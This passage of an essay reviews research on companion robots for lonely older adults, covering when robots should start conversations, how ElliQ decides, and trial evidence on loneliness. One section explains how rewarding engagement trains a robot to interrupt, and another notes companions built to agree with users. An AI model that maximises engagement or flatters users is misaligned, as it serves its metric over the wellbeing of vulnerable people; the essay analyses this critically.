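- Activity: is she reading, cooking, talking on the telephone or doing nothing much?
- Time of day: when does she usually get up, eat and rest?
- Earlier responses: what has she accepted, ignored or refused, and when?

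PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench includes scenes in which a person walks past, reads, uses a phone or chats with someone else, and the correct response is to remain available without interrupting. None of these scenes requires emotion recognition.

*When to Say "Hi"* (2025) reports that most earlier research on how robots should open a conversation used explicit signals such as distance, body position and gaze, often in laboratories. The paper describes software that instead learned, from recordings of unplanned encounters with a robot, when to greet people and what kind of greeting to use.

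A robot can also test someone's interest before it speaks. Meng and Cruz (2026), in *Initiation Safety*, programmed a humanoid to do this at a doorway. Ten times a second, its software combines the person's gaze, speech, approach and time spent nearby into an engagement score. The robot stays still if someone is only nearby. It turns its head after brief eye contact and its body after sustained attention, and drops back a step if the person looks away. It may speak only when the score is high enough and the person has responded to these silent signals. The owner can adjust the required score to make the robot speak more or less readily.

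Meng and Cruz replayed one recorded encounter to compare the method with silent signals to a plain threshold. With the plain threshold, the robot would have spoken after about 3 seconds; with silent signals, it waited about 10. They have proposed a user study but not reported one, so it is unclear whether people prefer the slower robot. At home, an older person may also want to talk to a robot without looking at it, for example while washing up.

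Meng and Cruz's main objection to the plain threshold is that a high engagement score is not consent. This seems right to me, since someone may stare at a robot because it is odd or because they are wondering how to switch it off.

Sometimes it is best for a robot to wait before it speaks. Horvitz found that users of LookOut, a program that offered help with scheduling, spent more time reading longer messages before they wanted help, so the program could delay its offer when a message was long. If a user did not answer, the program made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when it had calculated that the user was more likely to want help, or when it detected the user saying "hmm". A home robot could also wait longer for someone who needs extra time to hear and reply.

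A robot can learn from a refusal, but the refusal may be ambiguous. When the widow says no to ringing her sister, she may mean not now, not her sister, or never suggest this again. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of a proactive agent for daily planning, recommends that the agent learn from corrections. If it suggests a task at 5 p.m. and the user replies that she is commuting, it could ask whether she commutes at that time every day and, if so, stop suggesting tasks then.

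The best evidence about when a robot should speak comes from observing people at home. In a week-long study by Cha and colleagues, a hidden operator started conversations through a smart speaker in people's homes. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) tried to reproduce the study with people simulated by a language model. The simulated people agreed to talk extremely often while asleep, and less often while resting or doing chores. A robot tuned on such simulations could start conversations with people who are sleeping.

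### Rules, learned policies and language models

The simplest way to program a robot's timing is with fixed rules, such as a medicine reminder at nine. These rules are predictable, and a family can check them. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one person with Down syndrome who received spoken prompts from a voice assistant, many of them at fixed times. Over nine months, the participant received about five prompts a day for routine tasks and carried out 1,280 of the 1,350 prompted actions (about 95%), including all 270 doses of medicine. With only one participant, the study can't show how others would respond. Fixed rules also ignore what the person is doing, so a nine o'clock reminder will interrupt a conversation with a visitor.

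A learned policy uses data to decide when to speak. LookOut first learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and then kept learning from its user's actions. A policy that does well on recordings can still fail in use, because recordings can't show how people would have reacted to its choices.

Patel and Chernova simulated three households in which a robot tried to move objects to where the occupant would soon need them. Two earlier methods scored 0.63 and 0.68 on recorded behaviour, measured by F1, an accuracy score where 1 is perfect. When the researchers used a language model to simulate an occupant who could accept, undo or redirect the robot's actions, the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002. Each mistake changed the household, which led to further mistakes.

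Using a language model to make the decisions did not fix this. When Patel and Chernova simply asked one to predict the occupant's next moves, the simulated occupant performed about 2.7 times as many actions as without a robot. The model, GPT-4o mini, was small and old by 2026 standards, so a current one would probably do better. The researchers' own system used the same model only to sort past activity into goals, while separate software predicted the next goal and chose the robot's actions. This system reduced the occupant's actions by about 18%.

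That system also learned from rejection. It estimated how likely the occupant was to accept each kind of help and avoided repeating an action the occupant had just undone. When the researchers left rejected actions out of the training data for one of the earlier methods, the work saved fell by about 14 percentage points in a simpler version of the simulation. These tests involved moving bowls rather than offering company, but a companion robot trained without data on refusals might also perform worse.

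Language models have one clear advantage over fixed rules, which is that they can use facts no programmer anticipated. For example, if the widow mentioned on Monday that her sister was in hospital, a model might avoid suggesting that she call her. PASK's language model processes each new piece of information and chooses whether to stay silent, and its objective includes a penalty for intruding. But a model's fluency is not evidence that it can judge when to speak. Meng and Cruz suggest separating the choice of what to say from a check on whether the robot may start a conversation, so that a charming opening line cannot override the check.

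### Why rewarding engagement teaches a robot to interrupt

Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Suppose a company gives its robot a point each time the user answers a prompt and no penalty when the user ignores one. In the threshold rule, C is then 0, so the threshold is 0 / (B + 0) = 0, and the robot should speak whenever there is any chance of an answer.

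Such a reward also counts the wrong things. The robot earns a point when the widow answers out of politeness, and a crude count of interactions may also include her telling it to be quiet. The robot earns nothing while she is out seeing a friend.

*Pulse* (2026) tested how penalizing mistakes during training affects a software agent that learns to interrupt a task when its next action conflicts with something in its memory of the user. Before this training, the agent interrupted 494 times and was right 75% of the time. After training without a penalty for mistakes, it interrupted 557 times and was right 68% of the time. After training with a penalty of one point per mistake, it interrupted 346 times and was right 81% of the time.

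By my calculation, the penalty cut mistaken interruptions from about 176 to 65, but it also cut correct ones from about 381 to 281. The agent still completed slightly more of its tasks with the penalty. For a home robot, losing correct interruptions would matter more if some concerned a fall or a missed dose.

Training can also make a robot too quiet. In *When2Speak* (2026), a language model trained on examples of group conversation missed 52% of the moments when it should have spoken, but interrupted wrongly only 4% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a reward that accounted for both kinds of error cut the misses to about 20% but raised the false interruptions to about 20%. Which version is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a quiet home, most moments call for silence, so a 20% false interruption rate could mean frequent unwanted interruptions.

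If a company rewards a robot for engagement and counts use over a year rather than a day, the robot has some reason to hold back, because annoyed people will eventually use it less. The effect is weak because it comes late and depends on people being able and willing to switch the robot off. Someone with dementia, or someone whose daughter arranged the device, may put up with a lot of irritation before doing so.

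*Proactive Service Agents* therefore treats trust, engagement and acceptance as evidence to interpret, and warns against maximising them automatically. *ComBodied Agents* similarly argues that continued use should not become an agent's hidden objective. A company could instead reward a robot for progress towards things the user says she wants, such as more calls with her sister, and penalise it for every prompt. Such progress is slower and harder to measure than the number of replies.

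### How ElliQ decides

ElliQ's developers have published more than most companies about how their robot decides to start an interaction, but not enough for anyone to reproduce it. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), which has co-authors from Intuition Robotics, says that the device starts interactions based on what its camera and microphone pick up. Its algorithm uses the person's behaviour, the sentiment of what they say, their preferences in earlier interactions, and the time and context in their day. The paper does not give the weight of sentiment relative to the other inputs.

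The process begins with the user's goals. Intuition Robotics' *Proactivity 101* (2019) gives the example of someone who wants to stay in closer touch with family. If she has not spoken to a relative for a while, ElliQ may offer a video call. Clinicians and relatives can also recommend goals, but Oitzman and Demaitre report that the user has to agree to them first. Even then, a user who agrees to exercise more has not necessarily agreed to be prompted on a bad morning.

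ElliQ then has to judge whether the moment is right. Describing an earlier version of the software to The Robot Report, a trade news site, Skuler gave an example of a rule: suggest a run only if this is the first interaction of the day and it is before 10 a.m. That version also considered how likely a suggestion was to succeed. According to *Proactivity 101*, ElliQ stays quiet when the user is busy or has friends over, and may turn slightly when she enters the room to show that it is available.

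The signals feed into a confidence score that determines how intrusive ElliQ is, Skuler told Wessling. At less intrusive levels, the robot flashes something on its screen or turns on a light. At the most intrusive level, it turns to the person and starts talking. This resembles Horvitz's thresholds, except that ElliQ uses a light where Horvitz's system would ask a question. Skuler did not say whether the score also reflects how bad a mistake would be, as the threshold rule requires.

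ElliQ adapts by observing how its user responds. According to *Proactivity 101*, it learns how many times a day, at what hours and in what tone someone likes to be approached. A patent application by Amir, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), *System and method thereof for automatically updating a decision-making model*, describes an agent that acts, records the user's state, surroundings and reaction, and uses these data to update its decision-making model. A patent application shows what a company wanted to protect, so the product may work differently.

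Since then, Intuition Robotics has added several large language models, managed by software it calls a "relationship orchestrator". According to Oitzman and Demaitre, a separate model intercepts medical advice and checks for sensitive subjects, such as a mental health crisis, for which ElliQ has scripted responses. Hard-coded rules are the last safeguard. The current system therefore combines fixed rules, learned preferences and language models.

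Skuler told Oitzman and Demaitre that ElliQ interacts with its users 45 times a day. If the device starts 60% of interactions, as he said a few months earlier, it approaches an average user about 27 times a day, or roughly once every half hour she is awake. Broadbent and colleagues say the prompts come only "several times a day", so the frequency may have risen, or the company may count small exchanges differently. They also acknowledge that the prompts annoyed some users.

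The company set the original frequency during tests with about 200 people aged 62 to 97 in California and Florida in 2018 and 2019. It used interviews, usage records and, in some homes, an extra camera, but never published the results academically. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* notes that it is unclear how ElliQ learns, because the software is proprietary. The software also changes every three to four weeks, so an independent test might describe a version that people no longer have.

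It is also unclear what ElliQ's software is rewarded for as it learns. Broadbent and colleagues say that trust between user and robot can be classified by how often, how consistently, in how many ways and how deeply the user interacts with it. An abstract for the company's talk at the May 2026 Embedded Vision Summit says that ElliQ detects cues in the room so that it can intervene at the right moment "to maximize engagement". Engagement may therefore be the reward, but these statements do not prove it, and the company's emphasis on users' own goals suggests otherwise. Frequency of use is a poor measure of trust in any case, because someone who uses a robot often may be lonely, bored or polite rather than trusting.

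Some users clearly like being approached. In a company survey of 40 volunteers, reported in *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* (Skuler, 2022), respondents ranked being asked about themselves or their wellbeing highest for companionship, followed by greetings and goodbyes. Both behaviours are fairly low on the ladder. Offers of activities came fifth. The survey is small and likely to have attracted satisfied customers.

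### Experiments on timing

Recent experiments suggest that more initiative does not reliably make a robot more helpful. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people attempted an escape room with a humanoid robot. Some pairs had a reactive robot that answered only when addressed. Others had a proactive one that listened continuously, contributed on its own and periodically restarted the conversation. The proactive robot produced more interaction, but 93% of pairs succeeded with the reactive robot and 71% with the proactive one. Those percentages would fit 13 and 10 successes out of 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is therefore only weak evidence that initiative does harm, but it does not support the idea that more interaction means more help.

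Participants who had used language models before solved the early puzzles faster with the reactive robot, perhaps because they already knew how to ask for what they needed. Many 84-year-olds have less practice with these models and might benefit more from a robot that shows them what it can do.

A medium level of initiative may suit most people. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (2022) reports a 2019 study in which users of a robotic shopping assistant preferred medium proactivity to low or high. But the designers wrote the rules for each level by hand, so "medium" in a shop gives little guidance on how often a robot should speak at home.

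Even people in the same conversation disagree about timing. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) used unscripted group chats and asked the participants when an AI should have made a given contribution. Several moments were often acceptable, and some disagreements remained. Tests that mark only one moment as correct can therefore penalise a system for choosing a moment that some participants would have liked.

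The same division appears in *EgoAsk* (2026), in which a household robot learned about people's belongings by asking questions while they tidied or afterwards. One participant enjoyed chatting while working and found the later questions more of an interruption. Another found it disruptive to be asked so many detailed questions during the task. A third would have liked questions during the task, but the system was so slow that it was still asking about the first object after the participant had moved on to others.

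## Ways a robot could ease loneliness

Suppose a widow's loneliness score is lower three months after a robot arrives in her home. The robot may have kept her company, listened to her, given her something to look after, got her out of her chair or put her in touch with her sister. These explanations lead to different predictions about who benefits and what happens if someone takes the robot away.

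| Route | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Company in itself | Its presence makes the home feel less empty | The benefit ends when the robot leaves |
| Feeling heard | She talks about her feelings and gets a fitting reply | Robots that converse well help more than robot pets |
| Something to care for | Looking after it gives her a purpose | A robot that seems to need her helps more than one that only serves her |
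| Activity and routine | Its prompts get her moving or occupied | The benefit depends on what she does, and may outlast the robot |
| Link to other people | It prompts calls or gives visitors something to talk about | Her contact with people rises, and her loneliness falls as a result |

A robot may ease loneliness in several ways at once. Researchers could tell these apart by measuring emotional and social loneliness separately, since feeling heard should mainly ease emotional loneliness, while group outings should mainly ease social loneliness.

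### How the routes compare with established methods

Masi, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness*, sorted attempts to reduce loneliness into four strategies. The table gives their results from 20 randomized studies of people of all ages, along with results from *The effectiveness of remote delivered intervention for loneliness reduction in older adults*, which used the same strategies. Each effect is the difference in loneliness between the treated and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). A negative number means less loneliness in the treated group, and 0.2 is usually considered small.

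| Strategy | Effect in Masi and colleagues (studies) | Effect of remote programmes for older adults (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting distorted thoughts about others | −0.60 (4) | −1.04 (3) |
| Social support | −0.16 (12) | −0.47 (3) |
| More opportunities for social contact | −0.06 (2) | −0.13 (6) |
| Social skills | 0.02 (2) | −0.48 (1) |

In both reviews, the effects of contact and of skills could easily be due to chance.

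Masi and colleagues count regular companionship as social support, so a robot that keeps someone company or listens to her would count too. A robot that links her to other people mostly offers social contact. Prompts to be active could count as social contact if they lead to group outings, but not if they lead to exercises in the living room. Giving her something to care for doesn't closely match any of their four strategies.

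None of the five routes provides cognitive behavioural therapy, which worked best in these reviews. Lonely people tend to expect rejection, and the therapy teaches them to treat such thoughts as guesses to be tested. For example, if the widow believes that her sister has stopped ringing because she is dull company, a therapist might encourage her to ring and find out.

A talking robot could be programmed to do something similar, but many artificial companions are designed to agree. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists reliable validation of people's feelings among their distinctive features. If the robot sympathises when the widow says her sister doesn't care, it could strengthen the belief that keeps her from ringing.

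More recent reviews broadly support this ranking but disagree about the size of the effects. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025) pooled 280 studies and found that psychological interventions appeared to work best. It found an average effect of −0.50 across 122 randomized trials, compared with −0.20 in Masi and colleagues' review, but rated confidence in its estimates as low or very low. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of mechanistic loneliness interventions for older adults* (2025) reports an average effect of −1.11, with a margin of error from −2.19 to −0.03, so the true average effect could be very large or close to zero.

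### Company in itself

If a robot substitutes for a close bond, it should appeal most to people who lack one. In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, Baisch and Kolling (2026) gave a robot dinosaur to 29 older people, some living at home and some in nursing homes. They measured emotional, social and practical loneliness separately, and participants recorded daily how much they used the robot.

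Social loneliness was related to how well people accepted Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, at the start, but emotional loneliness was not. Most people used the robot slightly less as the days passed, and changes in use were unrelated to loneliness. Some aspects of acceptance also fell over the two weeks, particularly among people with less social support. Baisch and Kolling suggest that interacting with a machine may make people more aware of their loneliness. Disappointment with the robot's limited abilities could also explain the fall.

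The study's summary does not report effect sizes or how much loneliness changed. The study is therefore better evidence about who comes to like a robot than about whether a robot helps.

In *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults*, Tan, Lou and colleagues (2024) lent the wheeled robot LOVOT to five Singaporean women aged 66 to 72 who lived alone. In interviews after a week, one said it felt as if another living thing were staying with her. Another said the robot made her home livelier by following her around and greeting her when she came in.

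The researchers did not measure loneliness or use a comparison group, and a week is short enough that novelty could explain much of the enthusiasm. They recruited the women through an activity centre, so the women may have been less isolated than many people who live alone.

Whether a robot can reduce loneliness also depends on how lonely its owner is. *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults’ Acceptance of Robot Companions* (Rebola and Malle, 2021) followed 19 residents of independent and assisted living facilities who had a Joy for All pet for six months. The residents reported little loneliness at the start, and it did not decrease.

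Emotion sensing would help in this way only if it made the robot's presence more comforting, perhaps by bringing it closer when its owner is sad and keeping it away when she wants peace. The Singapore women felt understood even though the researchers had switched off LOVOT's camera, which ruled out facial emotion recognition. One woman said the robot seemed to understand her when she called it and it came to her blinking. Another sensed that it was sad when she told it its stay was ending. The researchers suggest that LOVOT may have picked up her emotional tone, but she could equally have attributed her own sadness to it.

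### Something to care for

All five women treated LOVOT like a child or grandchild. One called herself "nenek", Malay for grandmother, and worried about dropping it. She stayed in the living room at night so it would not be lonely, and felt bad about leaving it when she went out. A woman who had never married sang to it and watched its battery.

LOVOT also appealed to women who already had someone to look after, as two of the five were still caring for their grandchildren. Participants liked how little care it needed compared with pets, which need feeding, cleaning and expensive visits to the vet. One considered the off switch an advantage. If caring helps because someone depends on you, an off switch should weaken the effect, so the women may have enjoyed acting affectionately more than being responsible.

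Residents of a Canadian care home described a similar wish to care for something. For *It’s always happy to see me*, Hung, Wong and colleagues (2025) brought two LOVOT robots to 36 residents aged 80 or over for four weekly sessions. One resident, Ben, said that needing something to care for was part of being human. Others rocked the robots like babies, and a woman who made jewellery for other residents made a dragonfly for one of the robots.

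De Freitas argues that people have a caregiving system, separate from the one that makes them seek comfort, and that artificial companions can activate it by appearing to have needs. He suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible. Caring for a robot can give people a sense of purpose, but it could also make the robot hard to put away. A later section examines this risk.

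Emotion sensing seems to play little part in this route, because the robot has to display a need rather than detect one. A robot can affect people by displaying an emotion even when it has no information about theirs. In *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport*, Yueh, Lin and Lin (2026) had 53 older adults play a turn-taking game with two small humanoids that hidden operators partly controlled. One robot kept a happy face throughout and the other an unhappy one.

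Participants rated their rapport with the happy robot at 4.08 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.82 for the unhappy one. The difference came from games in which the robot mostly left the participant out, where the happy robot scored 4.44 and the unhappy one 3.77. When the robot included the participant, the happy face made no clear difference. The game lasted about 12 minutes, and the researchers did not measure loneliness. Even so, a test of emotion sensing should at least compare it with a fixed cheerful expression.

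### Feeling heard

The strongest experimental evidence for any of the routes comes from chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) compared a companion chatbot with a task-based AI assistant and a control condition, and found that the companion reduced loneliness more than either.

The researchers then estimated how much of this advantage could be explained by how heard participants said they felt. Feeling heard accounted for about 6 points of the difference from the assistant on their loneliness measure, and about 8 points of the difference from the control condition. Ratings of the chatbot's performance accounted for about 3 points and 1 point, respectively.

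That analysis can't fully establish the cause, because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but not to feeling heard. Someone whose mood had improved for another reason might rate everything higher, including how well the chatbot listened.

According to De Freitas, talking to the companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from session to session. If the widow's robot works the same way, she may feel better after each conversation but be just as lonely the next morning.

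In another experiment he describes, participants texted either a chatbot or a randomly chosen peer every day, and texting the peer reduced loneliness more. The comparison somewhat favored the peer, however, because the two people had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

The best case for emotion sensing is in easing loneliness, because a reply that fits someone's feelings seems more likely to make them feel heard. *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* summarises research by Dosso and colleagues in which older adults and care partners valued emotional alignment with a robot but also worried about stigma.

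A language model can often respond well to what a person says without analysing her face or voice. Emotion sensing would help only if it detected feelings she does not put into words, and did so accurately enough to improve the replies. A wrong guess could make her feel less heard. If the robot mistakes her concentration for sadness and offers sympathy, she may reasonably conclude that it has not been listening.

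### Whether a physical body helps

Most evidence about feeling heard comes from software, so it matters whether a body adds anything to a voice or a screen. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week randomized trial that compared typing to an AI with two ways of speaking to it. The trial found no significant difference in loneliness or in how much people socialised with others. A more human-like way of talking to an AI therefore does not automatically help, but the trial did not test an AI with a body.

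A robot's body makes some things possible that a screen does not. In *Beyond Companionship* (2025), six older adults imagined what robotic pets could do for them. They valued a pet they could hold, approach or follow around the home, and liked the idea of one that could carry a relative's voice, movements and touch. These were hopes, not results, and the paper does not claim that the pets improve mental health.

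Residents in Hung and colleagues' study also found drawbacks. LOVOT weighs about 4.3 kg, and one resident who could not walk was afraid to pick it up. Someone else found one of the robots "too much".

A robot probably needs a body to give people the pleasure of holding and tending something, and having one probably helps make a room feel occupied. A body may matter less for feeling heard. Researchers could test this by giving one group a talking robot and another group the same software on a tablet. They would also need to check how often people used each, because a robot on the kitchen counter may be harder to ignore.

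### Activity and routine

A robot's prompt to take a walk or finish a crossword could reduce loneliness by filling an empty afternoon or taking the person to places with other people. *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness* describes a randomized trial of behavioural activation with homebound older adults. In this treatment, participants set goals for connecting with others and planned how to get past obstacles, including distorted thoughts about people. Their loneliness and depression fell more than in a comparison group that had weekly social video calls.

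This is more encouraging for a robot that helps someone pursue her own plans than for one that only chats, since the comparison group also had friendly conversation. But the treatment combined activity with social goals and work on distorted thoughts, and a robot that suggests chair exercises provides only a small part of that.

A robot could give many useful prompts using only a schedule or a motion sensor. To add to this, emotion sensing would have to make people more likely to accept the prompts, for example by letting the robot suggest something easier on a bad day. It could also do harm if the robot stopped making suggestions whenever its owner seemed low, because that may be when the owner most needs a reason to get up.

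### A link to other people

A robot can connect people by placing a call or by giving them something to enjoy together. In Hung and colleagues' study, the LOVOT sessions were social gatherings of 30 to 45 minutes that residents' families and care staff also attended. A quiet grandfather smiled as he watched his family play with a robot. One resident asked the researchers to bring the robots to a lonely neighbour. Another, who was in a wheelchair, followed a robot around with a visiting child.

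The researchers describe the robots as a social catalyst, but they had also organised a social gathering. A visiting dog or a box of old photographs might have had the same effect. Without a comparison, the study cannot separate the benefit of the robots from that of the gathering. Some residents who often had visitors said they did not need the extra company, and two people left after the first session.

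Robots can also let relatives visit remotely. In *Longitudinal Study of Mobile Telepresence Robots in Older Adults' Homes*, Rheman, Baggett and colleagues (2024) studied robots that a remote visitor can drive around while appearing on a screen. They say these robots give a stronger sense of the other person's presence than ordinary video or audio calls. The visitor provides the company, so the robot doesn't need to infer anyone's mood.

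A robot can suggest a call without recognizing emotions, based on the date of the last one. To be useful here, emotion sensing would have to identify moments when a call would be especially welcome, or help a relative notice that something is wrong. Alerting a relative requires the robot to share what it infers, which makes any error more serious.

### The objection that artificial company dulls a useful signal

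Julianne Holt-Lunstad, a psychologist at Brigham Young University who studies loneliness and health, worries that ElliQ might help in the short term but could make people less likely to seek human contact. In Euronews' *Could tailored AI robots help alleviate the loneliness epidemic?*, she says that the unpleasant feeling of loneliness should motivate people to reconnect with others, and that it is unclear whether AI meets a need or is "just dampening the signal".

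Masi and colleagues also describe loneliness as a signal, like hunger, thirst or pain, that evolved to make people repair their social connections. On this view, a robot could lower someone's loneliness score without fixing the underlying problem. This objection applies most strongly to robots that ease loneliness by providing company or making people feel heard. A robot that gets its owner to ring her sister prompts her to repair a social connection, as loneliness is supposed to do.

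One reply is that some people have no one to turn to for company. A housebound woman of 90 whose husband, siblings and friends have died cannot easily act on loneliness as a signal to seek company, so it may only distress her. A wheelchair user in the Canadian study said that a robot is good if you have a disability and live alone.

Loneliness can also stop working as a signal to seek company in people who do have others to contact. Masi and colleagues explain that persistent loneliness makes people more alert to social threats and more likely to expect rejection, which can push others away. A little relief might plausibly make it easier for lonely people to approach others, but it does not follow that a robot would have this effect.

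People with few social contacts may not benefit most from a companion robot. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. The chatbot may not be the cause, since people may turn to one because they are already unhappy. The research also involved on-screen personas rather than robots at home.

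Holt-Lunstad's objection seems strongest for someone who has people within reach and a robot that does nothing to involve them. It is weakest for someone whose contacts have died or moved away, but even she might meet new people if someone arranged transport or a visitor. Because a robot is cheaper than finding her company, a family or agency could wrongly decide that there is nobody for her to meet.

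### Whether human contact rises or falls

The best causal evidence that AI use can displace human contact comes from people who mainly used it for practical tasks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random.

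Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and in-person interaction rose by about 0.18 more. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the study among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey.

The effects are small, and participants knew what they had given up, which may have influenced their answers. About 42% of the two-week group's comments described little or no change in their social lives. Still, the experiment suggests a risk separate from emotional attachment. If the widow used to ring her sister to ask how long to boil an egg, she might no longer have a reason to call once a robot can tell her.

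Observational studies of companion chatbots are less conclusive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who were more engaged with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers measured both chatbot engagement and human contact at that survey, so it may be that people with fewer opportunities to meet others used chatbots more.

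*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Its authors call the analyses exploratory and advise caution.

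None of these three studies used a robot or focused on older people, whose results could differ in either direction. A retired widow has fewer colleagues, so she may have less everyday contact to lose, but if she has only two or three conversations a week, losing one would matter more. Self-reports may also miss a gradual decline in contact, so researchers would do better to count calls, visits and outings for some weeks before a robot arrives and for several months afterwards, in homes with and without one.

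## What trials show about loneliness in older adults

In some randomized controlled trials, older people assigned by chance to have a companion robot became somewhat less lonely than those assigned to go without one. Most of these trials took place in care homes. In the main trial in private homes, human operators wrote many of the robot's replies. None of the trials was designed to measure the added effect of emotion sensing.

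A comparison group matters because loneliness scores can fall without any robot. Meier (2026), in *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, gives the scores from an American trial of video calls in nursing homes. Over 14 weeks, residents who had the calls improved by 2.9 points on a ten-question loneliness scale, but residents who received only usual care improved by 2.3. Without the second group, the researchers might have credited the calls with all 2.9 points instead of about 0.6.

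Some of this improvement may happen because people tend to join a study when they feel especially lonely, and many would feel better a few weeks later anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

### The Tokyo trial

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, tested BOCCO emo, a small tabletop robot, with people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. The recruitment flyers invited people to chat with a robot every day and did not emphasise loneliness. All participants scored as lonely on a three-question scale, and none had a cognitive or physical impairment. Their average age was 82, and 94% were women.

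The researchers randomly assigned 36 people to have the robot for four weeks and 37 to have no robot, and 34 people in each group finished. On the 20-item UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80, average loneliness fell by 3.7 points from 41.2 in the robot group and by 0.6 points from 39.3 in the comparison group. The difference of 3.1 points had a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.9, so the data are compatible with anything from a negligible benefit to a fairly large one.

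A drop of 3.1 points is about the same as answering three of the twenty questions one step less lonely. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial to detect a difference of 7 points, which they considered meaningful and took from an earlier trial of PARO. The result was less than half that, and the confidence interval excludes 7.

Well-being, scored from 0 to 25, also improved by 1.9 points more than in the comparison group. Depression, self-rated health and how often people laughed did not clearly differ between the groups.

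Participants in both groups had about 37 contacts a month with friends, neighbours and relatives, so many of them were lonely without being isolated. The number of contacts barely changed in either group. The robot seems to have eased loneliness without increasing human contact, though the trial was too small to rule out a gain or loss of nearly eight contacts a month.

### The people behind the robot

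When a participant told BOCCO emo about her day or a worry, the robot sent her voice message to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to speak. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, so a participant could get an answer at any hour but not always from the same person. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day with the robot. Relatives could also type messages for it to read aloud.

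The robot's software started some interactions, delivering greetings, quizzes and reminders about meals and medicine at set times rather than in response to anyone's mood. Murayama and Takase describe no emotion-recognition software, so any inference about how a participant felt would have come from the operator.

The trial compared a package of robot, attentive strangers, family messages and reminders with no intervention, so any part of the package could have reduced loneliness. The operators might have achieved the same result by telephone. One 90-year-old woman said that talking to a robot can feel mechanical, but that these conversations reassured her because they resembled talking with a person.

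Murayama and Takase argue that the findings probably apply to other companion robots, because many participants described experiences like those of people with fully automated ones. But people can describe two robots in similar terms even if one reduces their loneliness much more than the other. Large language models can now write fluent and sympathetic replies, so an automated BOCCO emo might do nearly as well, but it might do worse if participants valued communicating with a real person.

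Researchers could find out by adding two groups to the trial. One would talk to the same operators by telephone, and the other would use the same robot with automated replies.

Participants also knew whether they had a robot, which may have influenced their answers. SECOM, which provided the operator service, funded the trial, and its staff delivered and collected the robots and questionnaires. Participants filled in the questionnaires by themselves, and the analysts did not know who was in which group, which reduces the risk of bias from SECOM's involvement. The trial ended when staff collected the robots, so it is unclear whether the benefit lasted or how much of it came from novelty.

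After the trial, people in the comparison group could also have the robot for four weeks. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) combined both groups' results from their weeks with the robot. Loneliness fell by an average of 2.6 points among 67 people, but individual changes ranged from an 18-point drop to a 13-point rise. Scores also varied among people without a robot in the original trial, so these extremes are not good evidence that the robot greatly helped one person and harmed another.

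People who had less contact with others beforehand tended to improve more. This might mean that a robot helps isolated people most, but the analysis had no comparison group, and Murayama and Takase treat the result as a hypothesis to test. It also differs from the Stanford finding in the previous section, where people with small social networks who turned to AI companions for emotional support had lower well-being.

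### ElliQ's "95% reduction in loneliness"

ElliQ's maker says the robot tracks mood and starts most of its interactions, so a good trial of it would be especially informative, but its best-known result comes from a survey.

The claim spread in August 2023 with headlines such as *ROBOPAL ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95 among NYC older adults* (2023), from the International Council on Active Aging (ICAA), a trade association. In February 2026, *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (Small, 2026) still reported a 95% reduction. If that were literally true, someone who began at 41 on the UCLA scale, the average in Tokyo, would fall to about 21, one point above the lowest possible score.

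The 95% figure is the share of survey respondents who said that ElliQ had helped. Fortune (2023) reports it more accurately, quoting a New York official who said that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. A user who felt slightly less lonely would count the same as one whose loneliness had disappeared.

ElliQ's makers report that 95.9% of survey respondents felt less lonely with the robot. They offered the survey to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and 173 completed it (Andruszkiewicz, 2023, *The Results Are In*, company blog). Broadbent and colleagues report a lower figure from the same survey because they counted only people who chose "agree" or "strongly agree" when asked whether ElliQ's companionship made them less lonely. The makers' figure probably includes weaker agreement. The table shows how much the result varies with who calculates it.

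| Who counts as helped | Share of the 173 who answered | Share of the 278 asked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone the company counted as less lonely | 95.9% | 60% |
| Only those who agreed or strongly agreed | 80% | 50% |

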